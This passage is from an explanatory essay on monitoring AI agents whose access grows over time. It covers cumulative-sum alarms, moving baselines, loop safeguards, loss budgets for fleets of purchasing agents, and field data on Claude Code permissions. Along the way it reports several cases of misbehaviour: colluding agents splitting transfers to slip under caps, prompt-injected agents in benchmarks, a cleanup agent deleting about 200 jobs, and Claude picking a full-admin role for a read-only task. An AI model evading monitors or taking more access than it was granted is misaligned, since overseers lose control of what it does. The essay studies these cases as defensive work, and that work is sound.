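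All these experiments used tiny grid worlds, and exact relative reachability is impractical in anything much larger. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, published in 2026, generalizes the idea by allowing other scores in place of the Q-values. It also adjusts λ while the agent runs, which gives a guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. The penalties steer an agent's own choices, whereas the retailer's managers choose what access to grant, so the perverse incentives apply to access records only by analogy.

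The blind spots carry over more directly. Stepwise inaction makes the same comparison as an alarm that restarts every month, but the agent's total reward includes the penalty from every step, so small changes still add up, whereas the retailer's alarm discards each month's reading. Suppose each month's grants raise the refund agent's ability to achieve every auxiliary goal by 8%. Turner and colleagues divide by current ability, so the penalty is 0.08λ each month and 0.96λ over the year. Dividing by the original ability would make the year's penalty 1.52λ, which matches the real increase of 152%.

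### The cumulative-sum chart

Factories have long had a method for adding up small changes. An ordinary control chart, the kind Walter Shewhart introduced, raises an alarm when one measurement falls more than three standard deviations from its normal mean. It detects large jumps well and small persistent shifts poorly. In 1954 the statistician E. S. Page proposed the cumulative-sum chart, which keeps a running total:

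Cᵢ = max(0, Cᵢ₋₁ + yᵢ − a)

Here yᵢ is how many standard deviations measurement i lies above the normal mean. The allowance a is usually half the shift the operator wants to detect, and the alarm sounds when C exceeds a limit h. Taking the maximum with zero keeps C from going negative during a run of low readings, since a negative C could hide a later rise. A second sum tracks downward shifts.

A textbook chapter, *Time Weighted Control Charts in Phase II*, works through an example with a normal mean of 50, a standard deviation of 5, a = 0.5 and h = 5. The true mean rises to about 56.5 after the seventh measurement.

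| Measurement | Value | yᵢ | Cᵢ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 52.5 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
| 8 | 59.8 | 1.95 | 1.59 |
| 9 | 59.5 | 1.89 | 2.99 |
| 10 | 59.3 | 1.86 | 4.35 |
| 11 | 55.7 | 1.14 | 4.98 |
| 12 | 57.2 | 1.43 | 5.91 |

The alarm sounds at the twelfth measurement, the fifth after the change. No single value comes near 65, the upper limit of an ordinary chart. To detect a shift of one standard deviation, the cumulative-sum chart needs 10.4 measurements on average and the ordinary chart needs 43.9. The cumulative-sum chart also gives fewer false alarms, one every 465 measurements on average compared with one every 370. The ordinary chart is slightly faster for shifts of three standard deviations or more, so operators often run both. *Beyond boundaries* (2024) recounts Gary Lorden's 1971 proof that, as false alarms become rarer, no method with the same false-alarm rate has a meaningfully shorter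 worst-case delay than Page's method.

Suppose the refund agent's access normally moves up or down by about 5 percentage points a month, with no growth on average. A steady rise of 8% a month is then 1.6 standard deviations, so it adds 1.1 to the sum each month, and the alarm sounds in month five. Growth of 2.5% a month equals the allowance and adds nothing, though it amounts to 34% a year. So a chart that tracks monthly growth can still miss slow growth, though it misses much less than an alarm that restarts every month.

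The chart also depends on a sound reference period. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested ways to detect declining performance in long conversations with language models. In one set of tests, the decline began with the first turn, so the data that defined normal behaviour already contained it, and the best detector raised an alarm in only 6.7% of cases. Even in conversations without that early decline, a cumulative-sum rule developed on one model detected only 6 of 18 drifting conversations in a second model and 1 of 18 in a third. A retailer can count permissions far more reliably than anyone can score the quality of a conversation, but its first inventory may also be a poor baseline. If the agent started with a login it never needed, that login will count as normal in every later comparison.

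### Why a moving reference absorbs slow change

*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) treats monitoring deployed models as detecting change from a baseline, and notes that a fixed baseline may be inadequate once agents learn. Helm, Priebe and Duderstadt tested this in a simulation in *Control Charts for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026). Five language-model agents questioned one another on 50 topics and stored the answers, and the correct answer changed over time for ten of the topics. The researchers summarised the group's behaviour as one number at each step. With alarm limits fixed from an early period, the agents' ordinary learning set off repeated alarms. Re-estimating the limits from the most recent 200 steps removed most of them.

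The moving limits easily detected a harmful change that arrived within ten steps, but when the same change was spread over 800 steps, they moved along with it and missed it. Helm and colleagues prove that once a lasting shift has filled the reference window, the chance of an alarm falls back to the normal false-alarm rate. A cumulative-sum chart has the same problem if its reference comes from recent data. The proof assumes stable, independent readings, which the researchers acknowledge their simulation did not produce, though the mechanism does not seem to depend on this assumption. Helm and colleagues conjecture that no monitor can accept all legitimate learning and also detect every harmful drift.

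In their work, an alarm is false if nobody was acting harmfully, but the retailer also has to consider how much a faulty agent could lose. If the refund agent's daily payout limit grows by a factor of 2.5 because sales did, the growth is legitimate, but a faulty agent could still lose 2.5 times as much before anyone corrects it. An alarm on total access correctly signals that increase, but if it stays on permanently, it gives the retailer little help in deciding how to respond.

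### Safeguards that restart while the agent keeps running

Restarting also matters for an agent's safeguards. *Safety Does Not Compose* (Wu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that run in loops. A person sets one goal, and the agent then repeatedly finds work, does it, checks the result and stores what it learned. The agent's memory carries over between rounds, but commonly used safeguards start each round with no record of earlier ones.

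One repair is to carry over a risk score that fades by a fixed proportion each round, but then any single warning eventually stops mattering. A score of 0.8 that loses 30% a round falls below a threshold of 0.5 after two rounds, however long the agent runs. In Wu and colleagues' system, LoopHarness, the score stops fading once a fixed rule detects a definite violation, such as tampering with stored memory. In a matched test, the fading score stopped restricting the agent after two rounds, while the retained score restricted it at every interval they tried.

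A second mechanism limits the total damage. LoopHarness counts irreversible actions that break the declared rules or coincide with evidence of compromise, and stops the loop when the count reaches a budget B. This count, rather than the retained risk score, supports the paper's main theorem:

expected unauthorised irreversible actions ≤ B + m − 1 + m/δ

Here m is the maximum number of irreversible actions the agent can take in one round, and δ is the lowest chance that an AI checker detects a round containing an unauthorised action that the fixed rules would miss. The result depends on three assumptions.

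- Every irreversible action passes through one gate that counts it, and no round contains more than m.
- The checker's chance of detection never falls below δ, whatever happened earlier, and any detection stops the loop.
- Nothing lowers the count during a run, including restarts and restored memory.

The first part, B + m − 1, covers actions that fixed rules recognise as unauthorised. The count is at most B − 1 at the last check before the loop stops, and at most m further actions can happen before the next check. This part holds even if the AI checker fails completely. The second part covers unauthorised actions that the rules let through. If the checker has at least a δ chance of detecting each round with such actions, at most 1/δ of these rounds happen on average, each with at most m actions. With B = 5, m = 3 and δ = 0.5, the bound is 13, however long the agent runs. If δ is only 0.05,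 the bound rises to 67.

Growing access weakens this guarantee in two ways. First, the bound counts actions regardless of size, so thirteen bad refunds count the same as thirteen bad supplier orders. Second, fixed rules can identify an action as unauthorised only if it falls outside the scope the operator has declared acceptable. Each new permission widens that scope, leaving more of the agent's possible mistakes for the checker alone to catch. Wu and colleagues make the converse point that a narrower declared scope brings more violations under the part of the guarantee that always holds.

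In the researchers' main test, violations succeeded in 88.4% to 97.6% of episodes with the comparison systems and in 0.1% with LoopHarness, which still completed 96.9% of the corresponding legitimate tasks. Each type of violation targeted a particular component of LoopHarness, so the result shows that the components work as designed but is weaker evidence about unfamiliar failures. On held-out tasks with a different set of violations, the rate of successful violations fell from 6.2% to zero. The researchers used one random seed and one assignment of models to roles. They also stress-tested the checker, but their results do not establish a minimum value for δ.

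Because LoopHarness had no way to clear the retained score, no episode completed all of its legitimate work in tests designed only to trigger it. Wu and colleagues conclude that a person should clear the score through an explicit, authenticated step limited to a particular scope, and they reject letting it expire with time.

### A procedure for re-baselining

None of these papers describes how to re-baseline an agent's access, but their results suggest a procedure.

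1. At deployment, the operator records everything the agent holds and who depends on it, and nobody may overwrite this original baseline.
2. At each review, someone other than the person who granted the access lists all of it again. Every item needs a current task and a named owner, and access without both lapses.
3. The reviewer compares the remaining total with both the last baseline and the original one, and decides whether the retailer would grant all of it today to a system it had just bought.
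4. If the total has passed a preset multiple of the original, such as twice, a more senior person must approve it after seeing how long a recent withdrawal of access took.
5. The approved total becomes the new baseline for routine alarms. The original stays beside it, and running counts of irreversible actions continue unless someone clears them separately, with a reason.

With growth of 8% a month and quarterly reviews that remove nothing, the two comparisons look like this.

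| Review | Daily payout limit | Compared with last review | Compared with original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month 3 | $50,400 | +26% | 1.3 times |
| Month 6 | $63,500 | +26% | 1.6 times |
| Month 9 | $80,000 | +26% | 2.0 times |
| Month 12 | $100,700 | +26% | 2.5 times |

A reviewer who sees only the third column finds the same moderate increase every quarter. A method from factories can make the new baseline safer. Engineers sometimes restart a cumulative-sum chart with the sum already halfway to its alarm limit, in case their last adjustment did not work. According to the textbook chapter, this detects a shift of one standard deviation after an average of 6.35 measurements instead of 10.4, while the average gap between false alarms shrinks only from 465 measurements to 430.

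A critic could object that such reviews merely approve growth that has already happened. By the time a reviewer sees a permission, the agent is using it and staff have arranged their work around it, so refusing it causes immediate trouble while approving it causes none that day. Each approval then makes the larger total official. Requiring a justification for each item would not have stopped the refund agent's access from growing, because the agent used every permission it held. Field records of access reviews can show how often this happens, and operators can also check their own reviews. If access grows 8% a month, each quarterly review would have to remove about 21% of the access it found to keep the total from rising, and reviews that remove almost nothing are only recording the growth.

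Never updating the baseline would not solve this, because the alarm would stay on from month two and staff would probably learn to ignore it, even when the agent later gained something dangerous. If staff keep both the original and the updated baseline, they can use the updated one to detect new changes and the original to measure the total change. The trade-off that Helm and colleagues describe remains, because someone still has to decide which growth is legitimate.

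That decision is more likely to be sound if the reviewer has information that the alarm lacks. Wu and colleagues prove that if a monitor's observations are statistically identical in a harmful run and a harmless one, no monitor, however capable, can use those observations to distinguish the runs. Evidence from another source can make it possible to distinguish them. By analogy, a reviewer learns little by rereading the same access log, but could find a reason to refuse by asking warehouse staff whether they still need the agent to order replacements, or by turning off the supplier login for a day. The reviewer also needs to be able to act on that reason, which at the retailer depends on whether anyone else can still do the work.

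## Simulations of cumulative budgets

A budget can limit the harm an agent does between quarterly reviews, even if nobody has noticed a problem. If a budget allows $5,000 of losses a day and staff take four days to discover a fault, the agent can lose about $20,000, provided the budget measures losses correctly. With only its $100 limit on each refund, the refund agent could lose $160,000 in the same four days.

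Mohammadi and Bindschaedler tested this idea on a simulated fleet of purchasing agents.

### Pricing an action by what nobody can recover

The budget charges each action for its *residual loss*, the loss that remains after refunds, cancellations and any other recovery. A cancelled draft order might cost nothing, a completed order part of its price, and a signed long-term contract nearly its full price. Nobody knows the residual loss in advance, so the charge is a high quantile of its probability distribution. The simulation uses the 95th percentile, the amount that the loss stays below 95% of the time.

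In the simulation, the company recovers 75% of an order's price on average, and in 95% of cases it loses no more than 52% of the price. A $20,000 order therefore has an expected loss of $5,000 and a charge of $10,400.

A trusted service, not the agent, determines the charge for each action. It identifies the type of action from the tool, the address that receives the call and the form of the request, then looks up the price. If several types fit, it applies the highest price. Receipts from completed transactions later show how much the company actually recovered, so staff can correct the prices.

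### One purchase through three accounts

Each charge counts against three nested accounts: one for the agent, one for the workflow it is part of, and one for the tenant, the organisation that owns them all. An action can go ahead only if it fits in all three. In the example below, the ceilings come from separate tests in the study and the balances are invented.

| Account | Ceiling | Already used | After a $20,000 order |
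|---|---|---|---|
| Agent | $12,500 | $0 | $10,400 |
| Workflow | $150,000 | $120,000 | $130,400 |
| Tenant | $250,000 | $235,000 | $245,400 |

1. Before the order goes out, the runtime, which is the software that passes on the agents' calls, checks all three accounts. Each has room, so it reserves $10,400 in all of them in a single operation, and no other agent can claim the same room in the meantime.
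2. When the order goes through, the runtime confirms the reservation, and the $10,400 moves from reserved to committed.
3. If the order falls through, the runtime cancels the reservation and frees the $10,400. A later refund from the supplier also frees part of the charge.

Suppose an agent in another workflow then proposes a $20,000 order. The agent's account and its workflow's account both have room, but the order would bring the tenant's total to $255,800, so the runtime rejects it and charges none of the accounts. A person can still approve the order, in which case the charge goes to a separate, audited exception account and the ordinary ceiling stays at $250,000.

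### Fifty agents and one price alert

The simulated company has 50 purchasing agents, each responsible for one product line. An agent may place orders of up to $50,000, with a limit on how often it can order, and the company tolerates $250,000 of losses in a trading day. The median order is about $15,000. The day has 1,000 time steps. In 950 of them, each agent has a 0.05% chance of proposing an order. In the other 50, a supplier's price alert raises that chance to 5%. On average, the agents together propose about 24 orders during the calm part of the day and 125 during the burst that follows the alert.

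The researchers simulated this day 300 times. With only the limits on individual agents, losses exceeded the tolerance in every run and averaged 2.4 times the tolerated amount. With the budget, losses never exceeded the tolerance and averaged 0.48 times that amount.

The figure of 0.48 follows from the set-up. A budget of $250,000 allows about $481,000 of orders, because each order counts for 52% of its price. The average loss on those orders is 25%, or about $120,000, which is 0.48 times the tolerance.

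Without the budget, losses grow in proportion to the number of agents. They stay within the tolerance with ten agents, but reach 9.7 times the tolerance with 200 and 48 times with 1,000. The tolerance was fixed at $250,000 throughout, whereas a company large enough to need 1,000 purchasing agents would probably tolerate more. The figure of 48 is therefore a poor guide to what a real company would lose, but limiting each order still doesn't limit the total.

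Splitting a large order into small ones also defeats such limits. In one test, colluding agents split a $1.5 million transfer into pieces below the cap. The individual limits let all of it through, and losses reached 3.9 times the tolerance. The budget let through $459,000 however finely the agents divided the transfer, because the charge depends on the amount of money, not the number of orders.

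A circuit breaker, which halts every agent once observed losses reach the tolerance, needs no prices. When information about losses was instant, it kept losses to 1.03 times the tolerance. When the information arrived 50 steps late, the length of the burst, losses reached 2.2 times the tolerance, almost as much as with no shared limit. A company that learns about its losses from monthly supplier statements would gain little from a circuit breaker.

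### When the prices are wrong

The budget guarantees only that the sum of the charges stays below the ceiling. The researchers introduced errors into the charges in several ways to see how often real losses would exceed the tolerance.

| Condition | Runs with losses above the tolerance |
|---|---|
| Correct charges | 0% |
| Charges at half the correct level | 32% |
| Colluding agents pass off final transfers as refundable | 77% |
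| The burst cuts average recovery from 75% to 25% | 59% |
| The same, with new prices five steps into the burst | 39% |

With charges at half the correct level, a full budget allows about $962,000 of orders. These orders lose about $240,000 in total on average, so ordinary variation can push the loss past $250,000. Doubling the budget has the same effect as halving the charges, and it led to excessive losses in 33% of runs.

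Charges can also be too high. When they were four times the correct level, only 5% of the proposed value went ahead. An operator would soon notice because the agents would stop getting work done. A budget whose charges are too low, however, seems to work well until losses occur. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler therefore recommend erring towards high charges.

The drop in recovery is harder to guard against, because the same event can both prompt agents to buy and make their purchases harder to reverse. For example, a supplier who gets a hundred cancellations in an hour may stop accepting them. If a full budget's worth of orders lost 75% of their price instead of 25%, the company would lose about $361,000 while its accounts still showed $250,000. Raising the charges helps only if it happens almost immediately. Raising them after ten steps, a fifth of the burst, left the company no better off than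 never raising them.

Charging each type of transaction at an accurate rate allows more work as well as preventing losses. On a mixture of refundable and final transactions, the budget let through 1.8 times as much value as a cap on the total face value of orders, and 1.7 times as much as the best cap that charged every type at the same rate. This advantage shrank to 1.2 times as the types became more alike.

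### Blocked work and refilled budgets

The budget allowed all routine orders before the burst but only 14% of orders during it. Many of the refused orders may have been sensible, since buying early is a reasonable response to a price alert. After the burst, routine orders also had to wait until the budget refilled.

The simulations included several remedies. Limiting a rogue workflow to 60% of the tenant's budget raised the share of its work an innocent workflow could complete from 48% to 89%. Limiting each agent to 5% cut the amount attackers could move from $459,000 to $200,000, even when 40 agents colluded. Letting a person approve up to 50 extra actions per period restored 93% of the work after the burst and added $75,000 of approved exposure. These remedies also matter for security, because an attacker who cannot steal money could still use up the budget to stop everyone else from working.

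Refilling the budget creates much the same weakness as restarting an alarm every month. When attackers spread their transfers over three periods, the refilled budgets let through 72% of the total. The simulations also included a single account for all three periods, with a ceiling of 1.5 times the tolerance, but it either stopped ordinary work or had no effect. A company could keep a daily account to limit bursts and a longer one to limit slow campaigns, but the longer account would need a ceiling well above normal activity, and an attacker who took a little each day would still stay under it.

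### Whether real agents act together

The simulation assumes that one event can make many agents act alike. To check this, Mohammadi and Bindschaedler analysed 38,452 recorded runs from AgentDojo and τ-bench, which tests agents that use tools while dealing with users. About 22% of the tool calls had an effect outside the agent, such as a payment, a deletion or a message.

The analysis covered 165 τ-bench tasks with at least three attempts each and treated the attempts at each task as separate agents in the same situation. The external action that occurred depended on the task far more than chance would explain. In AgentDojo, the analysis covered 35 malicious instructions, each encountered in at least 20 runs on different tasks. On average, the same instruction led to the same external action in 84% of those runs, and the share was never below 48%.

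Agreement between attempts on τ-bench reflects skill as well as a shared weakness, because every competent agent will issue a refund to a customer who is entitled to one. The AgentDojo result is better evidence for correlated failures because those runs had different tasks. Neither benchmark records financial losses, so neither can test the assumption behind the 59% failure rate, which was that recovery becomes harder when many agents act at once.

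### What constructed prices leave open

In the main simulation, the charges and the losses come from the same probability distribution, so the charges are correct by design. A real company would have to estimate that distribution from experience. Among 20 past orders, only about one would exceed the 95th percentile, and for an unusual action such as signing a ten-year contract there may be no past cases. The simulated agents are also random draws rather than language models, so they don't react to a refusal by looking for another action whose charge is too low, as a capable model pursuing a goal might.

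Mohammadi and Bindschaedler acknowledge that constructed prices make the budget look safer than a real one would be. On the other hand, the simulation overstates the lost work because it leaves out refunds, which would free up room in the budget. The bookkeeping seems fast. In a separate timing test, reserving and confirming a charge took 2.6 millionths of a second, though on one machine with all the accounts in memory. A company with accounts on several machines would have to keep them in agreement, or two agents could spend the same money.

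A quantile can also miss rare disasters. Suppose an action has a 4% chance of losing $10,000 and otherwise loses nothing. Its 95th percentile loss is zero, so the budget would allow any number of these actions without counting them against the limit, even though a hundred of them would lose $40,000 on average. The researchers mention expected shortfall as an alternative. This is the average loss in the worst 5% of cases, which is $8,000 for this action.

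### Two other running totals

*The Controllability Trap* (Sahoo, 2026) had already proposed an irreversibility budget for military agents. Each tool call gets a score from 0 (a database query) to 1 (transmitting permission to release a weapon). When the sum reaches a ceiling, the agent must pause until a person authorises it to continue. It must also show the commander its planned calls and their projected total. In a worked scenario, eight surveillance drones can use up to 5 points each but no more than 25 in total. The scenario's numbers are illustrative, and Sahoo lists calibration among the main limitations.

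Because the scale stops at 1, a drone with 5 points could transmit five weapon releases before it had to pause. The rule also stops the agent only once the sum reaches the ceiling, so the last action can push the total past it. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler check the total before each action. They think Sahoo's simple addition suits settings with few actions and close supervision, but not large fleets where agents can split or disguise actions. But their own accounts also add up separate charges, which is why those accounts failed when a shared event reduced recovery.

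*Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) tested another budget, focused on rare, severe outcomes, with language models rather than random draws. Before each step of a task, the system generates 200 possible outputs, scores the risk of each, and takes a weighted average of roughly the worst 5%. If this average exceeds what is left of a 20-point budget, the system undoes the step and tries another action. After about three failed attempts, it ends the task with a safe reply.

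Across four models, the method cut the average success rate of attacks on Agent Security Bench from 77% to 45% when the malicious instruction was in the user's request, and from 49% to 30% when it was in material the agent read. On AgentDojo with GPT-4o, the rate fell from 47.5% to 3.9%, and the agent completed slightly more of its legitimate work. The method needed 2.34 times as much computation and wrongly flagged 37% of harmless cases in the AgentDojo test.

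Removing the budget did more harm than removing any other component, but this is weaker evidence for running totals than it seems. Without the budget, nothing blocked risky steps, and attacks succeeded at least as often as with no defence. To isolate the benefit of a running total, the researchers would need to compare one shared budget with separate limits on each step, using the same scores. The five variants they tested don't include that comparison. The budget also covers only a single task, not access that builds up over a year.

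### About 200 workloads in 90 seconds

*Give the Agent a Budget, Not a Token* (Malhotra, 2026) describes a real case of fast, cumulative harm at Anthropic, where Malhotra works on the systems that test and merge code. An agent was cleaning up computing jobs it had classified as unneeded. One step returned nothing, which removed the filter on the agent's selection, so the selection matched every job. The agent deleted about 200 jobs in 90 seconds, affecting roughly 20 engineers. Some of the jobs were long training runs that may not have had a recent saved copy.

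No attacker was involved. The agent was using Malhotra's own access token, so it did not exceed its permissions. The same permissions had been safe enough with a person, who would probably have stopped after the first few surprising deletions.

A neighbouring team then capped deletions per hour, with a separate cap for each kind of resource and each namespace (a section of the computing cluster). An agent needs no approval below the cap, and its allowance refills over time. People can bypass the cap in exceptional cases, but not from inside an agent's session.

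Malhotra estimates that a rate limit would have stopped the loop after a few tens of deletions, but this depends on how the limit is divided. The deletions averaged ten per engineer, so if each engineer had a separate namespace, a cap of ten an hour in each might have stopped very little. A further cap on the agent's total across all namespaces would prevent this, much as the tenant's account does for purchases. Because the limit refills, a cap of 30 an hour still permits 720 deletions a day if nobody responds.

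To decide which actions need stricter limits, Malhotra uses an *undo test* based on whether the agent can restore the earlier state by itself and how bad a mistake would be. If the agent can undo the action and the possible harm is acceptable, the agent may proceed and the system logs the action. Otherwise somebody else must approve it with a second key. For example, an agent may switch a new feature on and off for internal testers but cannot release it to customers. Deleting another engineer's running job also fails the test. The undo test is easier to apply than a residual-loss price because it needs only rough judgements, but its results can't be added up.

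Malhotra also considers whether people would notice a mistake. An agent may re-enable a disabled software test, because a wrong decision makes the next check fail visibly. Only people may disable a test, because all checks still pass after a wrong decision and a bug could reach customers. This rule gives the agent the actions whose mistakes are corrected quickly and keeps the others for people.

These limits work only if the system can identify which agent is acting. An agent that could state its own name might use up the allowance for "Sachin" and continue as "Sachin two". Malhotra's team therefore places a proxy outside the agent to hold the real credentials and stamp an identity on every call. Any jobs the agent starts inherit that identity. Mohammadi and Bindschaedler's guarantee also assumes authenticated identities, though they did not simulate what happens without them.

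*Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a stricter rule for similar computing clusters, under which agents could not delete certain workloads and would have to propose the change for review. Malhotra objects to such bans because a person ends up pressing Enter for every legitimate deletion. The rule also applies only to agents using their own accounts, so it would not have stopped the cleanup agent, which was using a person's token. However, the framework requires every agent to have its own identity, which might have prevented more of the damage than the ban.

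Malhotra's talk is one practitioner's report. It is good evidence that a harmless-looking agent can do this much damage in 90 seconds, but it includes no measurements of losses before and after the caps.

### Whether one unit can cover different harms

Money is a natural budget unit for a fleet that buys things. But the refund agent also holds customers' addresses, and the retailer depends on it to answer 400 requests a day. A single budget would need a way to convert money, access to personal data and the retailer's dependence into a common unit.

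Pan and colleagues' scoring rules show how arbitrary such rates can be. The rules give an action a base score between 0.5 and 12, then multiply it by 1.8 if the recipient is outside the organisation and by up to 2.5 if it involves personal data. Before a language model adjusts the scores, a harmless read counts for 0.4, so 50 reads would use up the budget of 20. An email to an outsider that contains no personal data counts for about 39, so the system would refuse it even if none of the budget had been used. The researchers chose the weights by hand, and a company that emails customers all day would need very different ones.

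Pooling can also hide a serious failure among many harmless successes. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (2026) tested a checker that had one error allowance for all the fields in an agent's tool calls, such as the recipient and the amount. With an allowance of 10%, violations occurred in only 2.9% of fields overall, but the checker let through every field attackers had targeted. With a separate limit for each type of field, it let through none of the targeted fields.

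Separate budgets avoid the need to convert different quantities into a common unit. Muruaga sets six ceilings for each session, covering delegation depth, total reach, irreversible effects, data sensitivity, combinations across domains and computing cost. Successful attacks fell in Muruaga's tests mainly because of checks on combinations and on the agent's declared purpose, so the tests provide little evidence about the ceilings. Bhati (2026), in *Beyond Code Generation*, proposes three budgets for coding agents: money, risk and human attention. Attention is a useful addition because every refusal sent to a person for approval takes some of that person's time. Bhati's proposal is conceptual, and its formula for choosing a plan still needs weights to compare the three.

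A running total suits money better than data exposure. If the refund agent leaks the retailer's customer list twice, the second leak adds little harm, but the total would count it again. Two harmless-looking datasets may identify a customer only when someone combines them, and a ban on certain combinations fits that harm better than a sum does.

Dependence fits worst because it grows without any action by the agent that a runtime could charge for. It can still make existing charges wrong. Suppose the simulated company recovers 75% of bad orders because experienced staff chase the suppliers. If those staff leave and recovery falls to 50%, the company would lose about $240,000 on average from a full budget instead of $120,000, with no change in any account. It may be practical to leave dependence out of the sum and treat it as a reason to reprice everything else. The operator would then need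 to estimate regularly how much the remaining staff could recover without the agent.

### Who sets the ceiling

None of these proposals lets the agent set its own limit, but they differ in who sets it. In Sahoo's scheme, the operational commander sets the budget for each mission, and national regulators set minimum standards for scoring actions. Parkinson and colleagues divide the job within a company, where the agent's owner decides how much access the agent may ever request and the security department decides which combinations it may never hold. This division seems sensible because the owner benefits from a generous limit and may not be the one harmed by a leak.

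Mohammadi and Bindschaedler point out that an organisation cannot simply set its budget equal to the loss it can tolerate. With the ceiling set at that tolerance, it used only 48% of the tolerance on average. The organisation might reasonably choose a higher ceiling, but the risk of excessive losses began to rise once the ceiling exceeded 1.5 times the tolerance.

Exceptions can weaken any ceiling. Parkinson and colleagues cite one vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission requests. If managers approve budget exceptions as readily, the effective ceiling depends on how many they have time to approve. Capping the number of exceptions, as the simulation does, limits how much they can weaken the ceiling.

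A company's ceiling also mainly reflects its own losses. If the refund agent exposes a customer's address to a violent former partner, the harm to the customer is far greater than the harm to the retailer, which may lose one account. An internal budget will undercount such harm unless a law, contract or regulator requires the company to count it.

### Budgets on access held

All the budgets tested so far count what an agent does. A supplier login would not count against the refund agent's budget until the agent placed an order. Parkinson and colleagues count the access an agent holds, whether or not the agent uses it, which comes closer to measuring what the agent has accumulated.

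Each minute of extra access uses up part of the agent's budget, and the amount depends on what the access permits. In the example settings, permission to read uses 1 unit a minute, to write 3, and to administer 9. The system multiplies the total by a factor that rises as the agent approaches a forbidden combination. Here that combination is the lethal trifecta, with outside communication broadened to include any state-changing action. The factor is 1.5 when the agent has one of the three elements and 3 when it has two, and the system always refuses the third. Repeated requests also use more units. The budget holds up to 600 units and refills at 5 units a minute. When it reaches zero, the agent loses all its extra access.

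In one worked example, a coding agent has to repair a failed build. If it reads the code first and requests write permission only after finding the fault, the task uses 93 units of its budget. If it requests read and write permission for 20 minutes at the start, the task uses 240. The agent can see these figures while it plans, which gives it a reason to choose the option that uses less. Nobody has yet tested whether language models would do so.

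In a second example, a malicious instruction makes the agent collect private code. It gains access to one repository, or store of code, each minute until the remaining budget is too small for a ninth. About 18 minutes after the first request, the budget runs out and the agent loses access to all eight. The agent also tries to publish what it has read. The ban on combining private access with publishing stops it, which the budget alone would not have done. Parkinson and colleagues say that their bound limits exposure rather than harm, since an agent can disclose data in seconds. They therefore want a ban or individual approval for access whose misuse would be irreversible.

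These figures come from a short simulation whose settings the researchers chose to illustrate the scheme. No experiment comparable to the 300 runs of the purchasing simulation or Pan and colleagues' benchmark tests has tested a budget for the access a system holds.

The scheme would also miss much of the refund agent's growth in access. Only access above a baseline counts against the budget, and if an agent requests the same permission in enough of its recent tasks, an audit proposes adding that permission to the baseline. The refund agent uses its supplier login every day, so the login would soon qualify. The owner must approve each addition, but Parkinson and colleagues warn that individually reasonable additions can still build up into too much access. An operator could reduce this problem by keeping a separate total that includes baseline access.

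## Field records of growing access, and alarms set on the total

The refund agent and the prices in the budget simulations are imaginary. Some of the most detailed public records of real agents concern Claude Code, a coding agent from Anthropic that edits files and runs commands on a user's computer. Until August 2026, it asked the user before each action by default. Users could relax this setting, and Anthropic recorded how many did.

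### How supervision changes with experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) compares newer and more experienced users who signed up after September 19, 2025. Those with fewer than 50 sessions automatically approved every action in about 20% of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share was over 40%. More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for users with around ten sessions. A turn lasts from the user's instruction until the agent stops.

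In Anthropic's interpretation, experienced users stop approving each step and instead watch the agent, stepping in when something goes wrong. This lengthens the correction delay, because a refusal prevents an action, whereas an interruption comes after the agent has done something. In software the difference is often small, because users can test code and restore an earlier version. Many interruptions also had little to do with danger. In a sample of 500,000, users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections (32%) or because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17%).

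The comparison doesn't prove that experience made people more trusting. A user had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750 within five months of signing up, and such heavy users may have been more willing to use automatic approval from the beginning. Anthropic acknowledges that some of the change may also come from people adjusting a cautious default to suit themselves.

The longest turns grew as well. Between late September 2025 and early January 2026, the 99.9th percentile of turn length rose from under 25 minutes to over 45. It rose smoothly across model releases, which suggests that better models were not the only cause. It fell somewhat after mid-January, while the number of users was doubling. The median turn stayed at around 45 seconds throughout.

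The same study covers 998,481 tool calls that customers' own agents made through Anthropic's public interface, as classified by Claude, Anthropic's model. About 80% appeared to come from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions, and 73% appeared to involve a person in some way. Only 0.8% appeared irreversible, but that is about 8,000 calls. Manual checks found that Claude sometimes marked calls as involving a person when none was involved, so the true share is probably lower. Some of the riskiest calls were probably security tests.

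Anthropic cannot reliably link these calls into sessions, so the data can't show what access any one customer's agent has accumulated. Anthropic can follow a user over time in the Claude Code data, but those data cover only one product, which people use mostly for programming. They do show one way that access grows. In 12% of the cases where Claude Code stopped on its own, it did so to ask for missing credentials, tokens or other access, which a user in the middle of a task has good reason to supply.

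Evidence on reliance is thinner. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users now average 20 hours a week with the tool, and that the share of projects on the code-hosting site GitHub with some coding-agent activity has more than doubled since late 2025. Hours of use show that people like a tool or find it useful, but they don't show what would fail if it disappeared.

### Permissions that outlast the task

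An automatic approval can cover one session or become a standing rule. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a standing rule that lets certain commands run without a prompt, and that this share was growing by about one percentage point a week. It puts the share who allow any command at 5%, and the share whose rules allow any program in a language such as Python at another 43%. The second kind of rule is almost as broad as the first, since a Python program can delete files or send data elsewhere.

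People who still received prompts approved 97% of permission requests, but rejected 39% of the plans that the agent submitted for approval. Most of the requests were probably harmless, so the high approval rate alone doesn't show that people were careless. Anthropic therefore commissioned an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, in which one prompt in each session displayed a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. An automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands.

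The testers worked in an environment set up for the study and had no project of their own to lose, which may have made them less careful. Anthropic also published these results to support a change to its own product in August, when the automated checker replaced prompts as the default on most individual and team plans. Still, the fall from 17% to 5% matters for any scheme in which people approve each addition to an agent's access, because an agent that asks often will probably get more of what it asks for.

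Agents can also seek more access than anyone intended. In one case at Anthropic, someone asked Claude to set up read-only access to billing records, and it chose a cloud role with full administrative control. The checker stopped it. Otherwise, the billing task would have worked, and nobody would have had an obvious reason to look at the role again.

None of these figures measures how many permissions agents hold but never use. An operator can check this for its own agents by comparing each one's permissions with what it has done.

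### Building an inventory

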